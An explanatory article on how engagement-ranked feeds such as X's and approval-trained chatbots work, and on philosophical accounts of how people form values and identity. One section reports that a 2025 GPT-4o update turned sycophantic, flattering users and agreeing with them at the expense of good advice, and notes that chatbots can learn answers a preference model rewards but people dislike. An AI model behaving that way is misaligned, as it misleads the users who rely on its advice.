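# Engagement-optimised and preference-satisfying AI and the formation of values and identity

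## How feeds and chatbots are optimised for engagement and approval

Engagement-optimised AI is software that chooses what to show people by predicting how they will respond. Its most common form is the recommender system, which selects and orders items such as posts, videos or songs for each user. Engagement means recorded behaviour, such as clicks, viewing time, replies, shares and return visits. Chatbots such as ChatGPT belong to the wider category of preference-satisfying systems, whose developers infer what people want from what they choose, say or approve of, and try to provide it.

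Computer scientists and philosophers have asked how such systems affect people's sense of who they are and their values, the lasting standards by which they judge what is worth wanting or doing. The answer depends largely on what each system maximises, which differs between feeds and chatbots.

### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

A large platform holds too many posts to examine each one closely whenever someone opens the app, so the software selects posts in stages. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code for its "For You" feed. According to the description X (2026) released with the code, one component fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another finds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. It turns the user's history and each post into lists of numbers, then retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates,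 old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked.

A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, then uses the user's record of likes, replies and shares to estimate how likely that person is to like, reply to, repost, linger on or report each remaining post, and to follow, mute or block its author. Engineers train the network on logs of what users did with earlier posts. It scores each post separately, so a post's score does not depend on which others are in the batch.

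The software then combines the probabilities into a single number:

score = Σ wᵢpᵢ

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of action i, and wᵢ is the weight the company gives that action. Unwelcome actions, such as reporting a post, carry negative weights. The network learns to predict the probabilities from data, and people at the company choose the weights, typically after testing new values on a random share of users.

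Suppose a feed has two posts to rank for a user, a friend's holiday photographs and a stranger's provocative remark about cyclists. The weights, which are invented, are 1 for a like, 2 for a reply and −10 for a tap on "not interested".

| | Like | Reply | "Not interested" | Score if a reply weighs 2 | Score if a reply weighs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
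| Cyclist remark | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.005 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

With the reply weight at 2, the photographs score 0.20 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 − 0.002 × 10 = 0.20 and rank first. Above a reply weight of 3.6, the remark ranks first, even though the user's tastes, the posts, the predictions and the other weights stay the same.

### X's ranking code in 2023 and 2026

Twitter first published its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan examined it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* and found a standard engagement predictor of the kind most major platforms use. Twitter stored the weights for each type of engagement outside the code because it changed them often, so it had to publish them separately. A like had a weight of 0.5. Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* recorded a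 reply weight of 27 just after the release, while ernests's *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* used a later list in which it was 13.5.

The system of that period had several separate components. X's own inventory includes a "light ranker" for a rough first cut, a neural "heavy ranker" for the final scoring, and services that estimated, for example, a user's reputation or the chance that two users would interact. X released the code of a replacement on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and X's owner, Elon Musk, promised a new release every four weeks. The new ranker is a transformer adapted from Grok, the language model of Musk's company xAI. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature, meaning inputs designed by engineers, so the network now infers relevance from each user's history of engagement.

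The working weights followed on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (the title means "Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"), gives the fullest list, from which these come:

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
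| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not a count of how many people have taken it. Social Media Today instead described the weights as points per action, and a mistaken claim soon spread that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). X's developers added a comment to the code explaining the error and noting that the probability of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. On those figures, the report term typically subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

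A reply now has 10 times the weight of a like, down from 27 times in 2023. The current ranker also predicts whether a user will pause over a post. Narayanan saw no sign of this prediction in Twitter's 2023 formula, and he approved of its absence because people cannot help staring at some things they would never choose to share. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code, counts about sixty predictions and finds a weight of 0.004 for each second of expected viewing. By those figures, 125 seconds of expected viewing add as much to a post's score as a like predicted with certainty.

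After computing the weighted sum, the software adjusts the order of posts further. According to JOPR, it multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75. It reduces an author's second post to 62.5% of its score and later ones further, but never below 25%. It also boosts some little-seen posts from small accounts and spreads out similar posts. About 35 of a few thousand candidates reach the screen.

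A platform can change a weight to fix a problem. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that predicted replies had been the largest cause of users seeing "ragebait", posts that provoke anger to attract a response. X had therefore given the reply predictor what he called a "15x boost" for friends' posts. By JOPR's reading of the code, X only quadruples the reply weight, adding 15 to the usual 5 when two users follow each other. Bier said the change had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) says its reporter had not noticed a reduction in their own feed.

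X has kept adjusting how its feed ranks posts. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an AI-assisted account of the early December 2026 release, the user Mick puts the weight for "not interested" at −55.72, after four increases in the penalty since August. The weight for a like has also risen, to 0.708, so the penalty has shrunk from about 86 times the weight of a like to 79 times. The same release checks candidate posts for labels that mark them as fishing for replies. According to X's description of the label, predicted replies to such posts do not count, but Mick could not confirm that this rule is live because one switch is not in the public code.

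### How developers train a chatbot on approval

A chatbot writes its answers rather than ranking existing items as a feed does, so its developers shape in advance the kind of answer it tends to give. They start with a language model that has learned to continue text and show it examples of good replies. They then collect many thousands of comparisons, in each of which a human rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one.

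From these choices they train a preference model, a second network that reads a request x and an answer y and gives out a number r(x, y), its estimate of how well raters would like the answer. The usual assumption is that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is one half, and if the first leads by one point, it is about 0.73. Training adjusts the preference model until these probabilities fit raters' choices. The developers then have the chatbot answer many requests, score each answer with the preference model, and adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. They usually subtract a penalty from the score when the chatbot drifts far from its earlier behaviour.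 Without the penalty, it may learn to produce strange answers that the preference model rates highly but people do not.

Besides using paid raters, developers can train models on clicks from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer in ChatGPT and similar products. These clicks are plentiful and come from real use, but only some users click, and a click does not record the reason for it. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on such feedback to an update of its GPT-4o model. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of good advice.

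Partly for such reasons, developers now also train chatbots on written specifications of how a model should behave. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are published examples. In one method, a language model compares two answers against the written principles, and its choice replaces a human rater's. In another, the chatbot learns to reason about the relevant passages before it answers. Ratings reflect a company's standards only indirectly, through thousands of choices by people who may disagree or be unable to check a technical answer. A specification can cover cases that raters seldom see, such as a user who wants reassurance about a bad plan, and the company can revise it without collecting every comparison again. Training on tasks with checkable results, such as computer programs that must pass a test, further reduces the influence of approval. Developers mostly do not disclose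 how much weight each signal gets in commercial chatbots.

### Time spent, return visits and approval

Discussions of engagement often run together three targets that a system can pursue separately.

Time spent is the number of minutes a person gives to an item or a session. X optimises for it directly, though only slightly, by giving weight to seconds of viewing, and the company seems to want to do so more. *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Musk described models that would better predict viewing time and identify posts that people read to the end, though X had not explained how much either would count.

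Return visits are harder to attribute to a single post because they depend on the user's whole experience of the app. Companies generally measure them by giving two groups of users different versions and seeing which group comes back more. *Ranking Tweets with TensorFlow*, Twitter's article on the TensorFlow blog (2019), reports that people were more likely to come back when the most relevant tweets were on top. It also reports that users were more satisfied, based on surveys and usage data.

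Survey responses, likes, thumbs-up ratings and a rater's choice between two answers are all forms of expressed approval. Each requires the person to make a judgement, if only a quick one.

Time spent, approval and return visits can easily diverge. Someone who asks a chatbot to convert a recipe from cups to grams may get a correct answer in five seconds, approve of it, and return the next day because it was so quick. The same person may watch videos until two in the morning and delete the app as a result. All three measures can also be high when the person, on reflection, would rather have spent the evening differently.

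### Advertising and the incentive to hold attention

Most social media companies earn their money from advertising, so they can usually show more advertisements the longer people stay in the feed. Chatbot companies began mainly with subscriptions, which earn money as long as customers think the product is worth paying for, however briefly they use it. That difference has narrowed. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for logged-in adults on its free tier and its cheaper Go subscription. By May it had announced extensions to eight more countries, including Canada, Britain, Brazil and Japan.

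*การทดสอบโฆษณาใน ChatGPT* (2026), the Thai edition of OpenAI's announcement on testing ads, describes how ads in ChatGPT work. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past responses to ads. The ads are labelled and kept separate from the answers, which OpenAI says they do not influence. OpenAI does not show ads to users it believes are under 18, or near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

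OpenAI had said in its January advertising principles that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and nothing in the advertising terms contradicts this. But the statement covers only one of the three targets. In August 2025 the company had written that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that the product is useful. Advertising also makes return visits worth money, since more conversations mean more places for an advertisement even if each conversation is short. This incentive does not prove that OpenAI optimises for return visits, but outsiders cannot check its statement against published weights for ChatGPT, as they now can for X.

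Some researchers and philosophers worry about such systems even when they work as intended and satisfy their users. They worry that giving people what they already respond to or approve of may weaken how people form values, develop an individual identity, and pass on a culture.

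## Why engagement, preferences and values come apart

A feed that ranks posts by predicted replies and viewing time treats behaviour as evidence of what people want. Economists call a preference inferred this way a revealed preference, an idea Paul Samuelson set out in 1938. A stated preference is one a person reports when asked. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that both are flawed measures. People can choose only among the options in front of them, and their answers change with the wording of the question.

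A reflective preference is one that a person still endorses after thinking it over. Surveys can miss it because people often answer them in a hurry. Values differ from engagement and preferences because they give reasons for choosing one thing over another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a preference as only an ordering of two options, with no account of why one is better. People build their preferences from values such as health, honesty or beauty. Someone who values health, for example, may prefer cycling to driving and an early night to a late film. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticises AI developers for treating a moral commitment and a passing taste as the same sort of feedback.

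### The smoker, the reader and the convert

A smoker who wants to quit but buys a packet every day has a revealed preference for cigarettes. The smoker may say at one moment that they want a cigarette and at another that they want to stop, and both are stated preferences. The wish to stop is also a reflective preference, because the smoker still holds it after thinking it over and judges the craving by it. Ashton and Franklin call such a wish a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, since a burger restaurant next door may change what someone wants for lunch but not whether they want to be healthy. They add that people may feel guilty about a pleasure without wanting to lose it.

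According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), public health institutions already regard the wish to smoke as a product of addiction and misinformation, and therefore consider it legitimate to try to change it. Few people object, partly because many smokers agree.

The person who means to read long books but watches clips looks similar, but here reflection could support either the intention or the behaviour. The reader may resolve to put the phone in a drawer, or may realise that they mostly wanted to be seen with the books and that half an hour of clips is a sensible way to rest after work. In the second case their behaviour was the better guide, and a platform that always prioritised what users say over what they do would have served them badly.

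People also leave out a great deal when they describe what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), a language model interviewed people about their ideal feed, suggesting refinements and raising awkward cases. 48% of participants preferred the feed built from the interview, and 29% liked it less. The preference was strongest among those who had at first left out their more particular tastes.

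Suppose someone is argued out of supporting the death penalty by a friend, and is glad of it. They used to want articles that backed their old view and no longer do. A system that served the earlier preference would have kept the argument away from them. Ashton and Franklin therefore reject designs that simply prevent a recommender from changing what people want. A good recommender would need to take into account which changes a user would welcome and how they would want them to happen, since most people are happy to change through learning but not through manipulation. They concede that a recommender could also alter these meta-preferences, and so produce users who approve of what it has done to them. A user's later approval is therefore weak evidence by itself that a change was acceptable.

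### A user who stays longer and gets less

What people do can differ from what they want even without addiction or a greedy company. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) start with the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps. The host kindly refills it, although the guest was hoping that someone would take it away. The platform in their model is like this host. It aims only to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

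The user in the model has a deliberate side and an impulsive side, and sees items one at a time. Each item is worth v on average to the deliberate side, but takes time the user could have spent on something else worth W. After each item, there is a probability q that the deliberate side still has an appetite for more. Once that appetite is gone, further items are worth nothing to the deliberate side but still take the same time. With probability p, called "moreishness", an item triggers the impulsive side, and the user moves on to the next item before the deliberate side can intervene.

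A session therefore falls into two parts. While the appetite lasts, the user sees 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that the user wants to leave but cannot until an item fails to grip, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. Adding the two parts gives:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The deliberate side can foresee all this, and if the expected benefit is negative it never opens the app. With the invented values v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, rising moreishness has these effects:

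| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

When moreishness is the only thing that varies, engagement provably peaks at the point where the user gets nothing from the platform. Engineers who watched only session length would see steady improvement until, without warning, their heaviest users deleted the app.

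Better content also lengthens sessions. Suppose moreishness stays at zero and the platform finds material that holds the deliberate side's interest for longer, raising q to about 0.93. Sessions again reach 14 items, but the net benefit is now 7 rather than 1, so session length alone cannot distinguish the two cases. In a mixed case, where more gripping items are also more worthwhile, extra engagement can help the user up to a point and then start to hurt. Engagement is therefore not harmful in itself under this model, and a platform can safely encourage more of it for some kinds of content.

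Kleinberg and colleagues treat the preferences of a person's deliberate side as the person's actual preferences. The example of the reader of clips gives some reason to doubt this. Their model also assumes that a user's tastes stay the same from one session to the next. They distinguish moreishness from addiction, in which past consumption changes the value of later consumption. The model can therefore explain why people regret an evening online, but it cannot represent a change in what they value.

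### The inversion problem

The same three researchers and the economist Jens Ludwig later described the general difficulty in *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023). They define an inversion problem as one in which the goal depends on a mental state that the data do not record, so someone has to infer that state from behaviour. They compare this to sonar. A submarine's crew knows only how long each pulse of sound takes to return, and needs physics to turn that time into a distance, because the speed of sound depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. Inferring preferences from clicks likewise requires a theory of psychology, but people forget this because the meaning of a click seems obvious. More data on clicks makes clicks easier to predict but does not provide that theory.

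One of their examples is an imaginary "smart pantry" that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and manages it by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects how quickly the bags disappear and orders larger ones. It misreads the owner's preference and undoes the arrangement that kept the appetite in check.

Poor self-control is only one reason people's behaviour can differ from what they want or value. A program trained on radiologists' diagnoses will learn the mistakes they make when tired along with their expertise. The paper also describes an audit of Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues, which found that the News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even after allowing for how much the content interested the user. When asked, users valued posts from both groups of friends about equally. The pattern did not appear in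 Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more slowly, so the researchers attribute it to quick, automatic reactions.

The authors suggest two partial remedies. One is to survey a small sample of users to learn how their behaviour relates to their considered wishes. The other is to compare quick signals, such as clicks, with more deliberate ones, such as reading to the end or commenting. Commenting is a doubtful choice on X, where the former head of product said predicted replies were the largest cause of ragebait. Which actions are deliberate seems to vary with the platform and the post.

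### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured the gap on Twitter. They recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online panel between 11 and 27 February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts in each person's algorithmic timeline, hiding them from view as it did so. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged the posts from both timelines in a single random order. They said whether they wanted to see posts like each one on Twitter, what its author seemed to feel and what they felt themselves. For political posts, they also rated the slant, any hostility towards the other side, and how the post left them feeling about each side.

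The researchers reported the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much posts in the chronological timeline usually vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Outcome | Algorithmic timeline compared with chronological (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political posts | +0.75 |
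| Anger felt by readers, all posts | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers, all posts | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's opponents or own side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

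Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic timeline, so revealed preference clearly favoured it. Stated preference barely favoured it, as users liked its posts very slightly more overall but its political posts less. Readers also reported more of every emotion they were asked about, although the researchers had expected that a ranker tuned to bring people back would leave them happier and less angry. These effects are modest and do not suggest that users hated the timeline. Engagement and stated preference conflicted mainly over political posts.

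The researchers then built a third timeline from the ten posts, out of about twenty, that each person said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, and its readers felt happier. But it was less partisan mostly because it contained fewer posts from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about as common as in the algorithmic timeline. Ranking by stated preference may give people more of what they already agree with. A variant that broke ties in favour of posts without hostility greatly reduced hostility and avoided this side effect. These analyses were exploratory, and the algorithm had picked about half of the available posts, so there may have been few civil posts by opponents to choose from.

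On Facebook, people judged friends of another race or religion more fairly when they took their time than when they reacted quickly. On Twitter, people still preferred their own political side after stopping to think. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly deliberate. If so, a platform cannot count on reflection to make its users more open to political opponents.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Past recommendations had also influenced whom they followed, and so what appeared in their chronological timelines. The audit captured a single, unusual moment. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the same data, matching 188 left-leaning participants with 188 right-leaning ones. Elon Musk's account appeared in the algorithmic timelines of 179 of these 376 participants,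 but in the chronological timelines of only 94. The data come from the month before Twitter published its code, so they describe the ranker used then, not the transformer whose code X released in 2026.

A later audit, reported in August 2026, measured values. According to Engadget, 715 American users of X installed an extension that collected their For You and Following feeds. Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees With You* explains that the researchers scored the posts on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scale, which covers values such as security, achievement and benevolence, and compared the scores with each user's own profile. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to appear in the For You feed than posts that matched them. Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, said in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*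 that the ranker seemed to learn more from replies than from more common actions. Users who replied to posts that offended them then received more such posts.

The later audit suggests that the gap found on Twitter in early 2023 has persisted. But *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) acknowledges that what people want in a feed may differ from their personal values. A pacifist may follow war news closely, and someone who values humility may enjoy boastful boxers. To show that the feed fails such people, researchers would also need to ask, as Milli and colleagues did, whether they want to see the posts.

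### Lerman's account of functional misalignment

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, uses these findings to explain wider social harms. Functional misalignment is a systematic mismatch between a system's objective, which is to predict behaviour accurately, and the human goals that the predictions are meant to serve. It occurs when the software works exactly as its designers intended. Lerman distinguishes behaviour from preferences, and also from values, commitments and the sense of identity, which exposure to the system may itself reshape. The model of the two-sided user does not include this reshaping.

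On this account, fast emotional reactions are easy to predict because they are frequent and similar from person to person, especially when people have too much to read. A ranker trained to predict behaviour therefore comes to rely on them. Its rankings then affect what people do next, and that behaviour becomes its new training data, so small early differences grow. Across millions of users, the result may be something nobody chose, such as deeper hostility between political groups.

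Lerman illustrates the feedback with MusicLab, a 2006 experiment in which people rated songs by unknown artists. When the site ranked songs by earlier downloads, a few songs dominated, and a song's popularity varied widely between identical copies of the site. A song's quality poorly predicted its success. MusicLab did not personalise anything, so feedback can distort the link between popularity and quality even when the software has no information about the individual.

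If Lerman is right, platforms will not close the gap by collecting more behavioural data or predicting behaviour more accurately, because both make them better at the wrong task. Publishing the ranking formula would not close it either. X's users can now look up how much weight a reply carries in the ranking, but replies still boost the posts that provoke them.

Lerman offers a framework and a research agenda, and the evidence is uneven. The audits support the claim that engagement rankers favour emotional material, but the evidence that this causes polarisation or poor mental health among teenagers is much weaker. Lerman acknowledges that researchers dispute the causal effect on mental health. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on hostility between parties. Such experiments cannot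 rule out slower effects from changes in what everyone learns to post. Lerman also recommends asking people for their reflective preferences, but on Twitter the posts users said they wanted were no less hostile to opponents.

### Whether reflective preferences would be enough

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a platform would still have the wrong target even if it solved the inversion problem and knew what each user would want on reflection. One reason is that reflection sometimes produces no preference. They imagine someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. After careful thought, this person may find neither option better, nor the two equally good, because the values involved have no common scale. A system that ranks the options anyway is acting on a preference the person does not have.

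People's preferences also change over time, which makes it harder to decide which ones a system should satisfy. When people discover what they had wanted all along, a system could aim at what they would want if they were better informed. But preferences also change in other ways. Some people take up an art in order to learn to love it. Others lower their hopes to fit what is available, as Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have described among people living in deprivation. In such cases the later preferences may be no better informed than the earlier ones, so a system cannot choose between them on that basis.

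Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead judge each system by standards suited to its role. A good assistant admits that it may not know what a person wants, and it helps them understand their options but leaves hard choices to them. It sometimes puts their values ahead of an immediate request, allows those values to develop, and considers other people's interests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think chatbot training already works partly this way, since raters usually judge which answer is more helpful or truthful rather than which they would personally enjoy. On this view, a system should treat preferences as evidence about values rather than maximise them. The role of a feed is harder to define because it resembles a newspaper editor, a television channel and a gossiping friend, and people hold these to very different standards.

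Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, doubts that anyone can extract values from individuals, because values arise in shared practice. The paper cites Clifford Geertz's study of cockfights in Bali, where a man might stake a large part of a year's income, at even odds, on a bird that was visibly outmatched. Someone who saw only the bet would infer that he liked reckless gambling, but in the village he was showing loyalty to his allies and saving face. A better questionnaire would not capture this unless its author already understood the village.

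Those who defend preferences as a target argue that if a system does not give people what they want, it gives them what someone else thinks they should want. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which favours AI that supports human flourishing, accepts that this is a real problem. It asks when a system may resist a person's stated wishes for the sake of their long-term good, and who has the standing to say what that good is. A defender of preferences can reply that a system should almost never resist those wishes, and that the person decides what is good for them. Mistakes about preferences are also easier to correct, because users can tell a company that it has misjudged what they want. If the company is instead sure of what is good for them, it can treat their complaints as a symptom of the problem it is trying to fix.

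*Constructive Alignment* replies that systems which structure people's interactions are never neutral, and that it can be right to reshape preferences distorted by addiction, misinformation or injustice. The danger is that people can misjudge which preferences are distorted. American psychiatrists believed they were helping when they classed homosexuality as a disorder, as they did until 1973.

A system built to satisfy preferences still reflects its designer's values, because someone has to decide whose preferences count, when to measure them, and how much a reply should weigh against a like. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn of a "tyranny of creator values" even when a powerful AI is built to maximise everyone's combined preferences. They propose instead that the people affected negotiate the standards for each kind of system. Such negotiations would resolve the objection that designers impose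 their values, but at present companies write most of the standards themselves.

The defence is more convincing as a limit on what a system may do to people against their will than as a reason to maximise what they choose. A platform can avoid pushing a contented smoker to quit without filling the smoker's feed with whatever they cannot stop watching. But a right to refuse is most valuable to someone who already knows what they care about. A fifteen-year-old choosing what to watch is still partly working that out, and may not yet have a settled reflective preference for the platform to respect.

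## How people come to have values and an identity

Philosophers disagree about how people get from passing wants to lasting values. Some have proposed tests for whether a want is truly a person's own, and others describe how someone comes to value something they did not value before. Psychologists have studied how separate commitments come together in an identity.

Suppose a listener who likes well-made pop songs hears a friend's recording of a Béla Bartók string quartet. It sounds harsh and shapeless, but the friend obviously loves it. The listener decides to try to love it too, and two years later does.

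Someone who has come to value Bartók's music has changed more than their opinion of it. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, follows the philosopher Samuel Scheffler in treating valuing as a combination of four things: a belief that something is good, an emotional sensitivity to it, a tendency to see it as a reason for acting, and a sense that these responses are justified. Callard believes that opera is valuable without valuing it in this sense. It matters little to her, and her friends would be puzzled if she travelled to Germany to hear some.

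### Making a want one's own

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people differ from other animals because they can have wants about their own wants. A listener who wants to put on a pop song has a first-order desire, and if they also want to want to hear a quartet, that is a second-order desire. Frankfurt calls it a second-order volition if the listener wants the desire for the quartet to determine what they do. Ashton and Franklin's meta-preferences are second-order desires.

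Frankfurt contrasted an addict who hates the addiction with a "wanton", who follows whichever desire is strongest and does not care which it is. The addict has a second-order volition, a desire about which desire to act on, but the craving keeps overriding it. Pomona College's course notes on Frankfurt explain that neither person has free will in his sense, because the addict's will is not the one the addict wants and the wanton has no view about which will to have.

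By this standard the listener's love of Bartók is their own after two years, because they want to have it and it now moves them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sets out the main objections to this standard. Identifying with a desire might only mean admitting that one has it, which an unhappy addict can do. Or it might mean approving of it, but people have many traits that are plainly theirs and that they do not approve of. Manipulation can distort wants about wants as easily as ordinary ones. If those wants must then be confirmed by higher judgements, the higher judgements need confirming too, and the series never ends. Frankfurt required the identification to be wholehearted, but a thoroughly manipulated person can be wholehearted too.

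Charles Taylor takes up Frankfurt's idea in *What is Human Agency?* (1985) and distinguishes weak from strong evaluation of desires. Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, illustrates the difference with someone eating ice cream on a beach. Weak evaluation is choosing vanilla over strawberry because one feels like it. Strong evaluation is judging that saving a child who is drowning nearby is worthier than finishing the ice cream. People who stop liking vanilla owe nobody an explanation, but they could not dismiss a loss of concern for drowning children in the same way. For Taylor, the standards behind strong evaluations do not depend on what a person happens to want, and the most basic of these evaluations define who that person is.

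A listener who chooses between pop and Bartók by mood is evaluating weakly. Strong evaluation begins when they hear a Bartók quartet as honest and start to find some of their old songs sentimental. They need words for that contrast, which they learn from people who already use them. A sceptic could object that such standards are only the prejudices of a class or a period, since a taste for difficult music has often been a way to look educated. Taylor rejects the view that values are projections onto a neutral world. He argues that people cannot deliberate, or make sense of their lives, without ranking some ends above others. This is a stronger argument for the need for strong evaluations than for the correctness of any particular one.

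John Christman's test looks at how a desire arose. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had they attended (quoted in Mele, 2020, *History and Personal Autonomy*). Christman also requires that nothing was suppressing their ability to reflect, and that they are minimally rational and not deceiving themselves. Suppose a hypnotist gives someone a love of Bartók overnight, and wholehearted approval of that love. The desire passes Frankfurt's test because the person approves of it, but it fails Christman's if they would have objected to the hypnosis.

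Christman's test allows for a lot of influence. It has to, because nobody forms their tastes from nothing. The friend influenced the listener openly, and the listener had no objection. But it can be hard to tell whether someone would have objected to a process they never noticed, because the answer may depend on accidents such as their mood at the time. People can also object to how they came to value something and still value it. A pianist may hate the way a harsh teacher drilled them and still love to play, and it seems odd to conclude that the love is not theirs.

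### Coming to value something new

Frankfurt, Taylor and Christman give little account of the two years in between. The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) thought that people form their goals as they act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy* illustrates this with a newborn, who at first cries without purpose and starts crying to be fed only after noticing that crying brings food. What a child later wants depends on how others respond. Parents who answer every cry in the same way raise children whose desires multiply without regard for anyone else. Parents who respond more selectively shape both what their children want and how they try to get it.

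Most conduct soon becomes habit, and people start to reflect when a habit stops working. Someone who loves ice cream but keeps getting stomach aches finds the cause, imagines the alternatives, and may end up wanting the lactose-free kind. Dewey treats a judgement that something is worth wanting as a hypothesis, roughly that you will like it if you try it. People test the hypothesis by living according to it.

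Someone may start listening to a piece of music only to share a friend's pleasure in it. By the tenth hearing they recognise a rhythm passing from one instrument to another and want to hear where it goes. They could not have had that aim before they began listening. Dewey distinguished a novice from a connoisseur who likes the same piece. The connoisseur can say which features they like, and has heard enough to be confident that they will still like the piece when they know it better.

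In the chapter reproduced as Owl Eyes' *Aims in Education*, Dewey argued that where social relationships are unequal, some people's aims come from outside and serve "more ulterior ends of others". One weakness of his experimental test is that people judge the results of living by a value with reactions that the experience may have changed. Dewey's partial answer was that they should consider the widest consequences, for others as well as themselves, and always be ready to revise their judgement.

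Callard uses "aspiration" to mean the work of acquiring a new value. She distinguishes this from self-cultivation, in which people change themselves to serve a value they already hold. Her own example of self-cultivation is giving up vegetarianism because refusing her Hungarian relatives' food conflicted with her idea of a good guest. She could see in advance what she would gain, since hospitality already mattered to her. Her example of an aspirant is Bill, who has never been a fan of classical music. He takes a music appreciation class, listens to a piece every night before bed and subscribes to the symphony. He could not convincingly say he was doing this for the intrinsic value of music, because he does not appreciate that value yet.

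The Bartók listener is in the same position, so it is hard to say what reason they have to keep listening. In *Aspiration*, Callard proposes a special kind of reason, which she calls "proleptic", that combines something that appeals to the person now with a value they only partly grasp so far. *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (Katsafanas, 2019) discusses her example of a music student who promises herself chocolate for listening to a little more of a symphony. The student also wants a good grade, but unlike a classmate who takes the course only for the grade, she would not accept it without learning to appreciate music.

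Aspirants have only a weak grasp of what they are after, so they look for mentors and are sensitive to their mentors' judgement, while hoping eventually not to need it. Callard's best teacher would stare at her intently as she spoke and often reply only "Another sentence", and Callard would find that she had one. Callard therefore rejects the idea of students as consumers, because a good consumer knows what they want before entering the shop, whereas students go to college partly to find out what they want.

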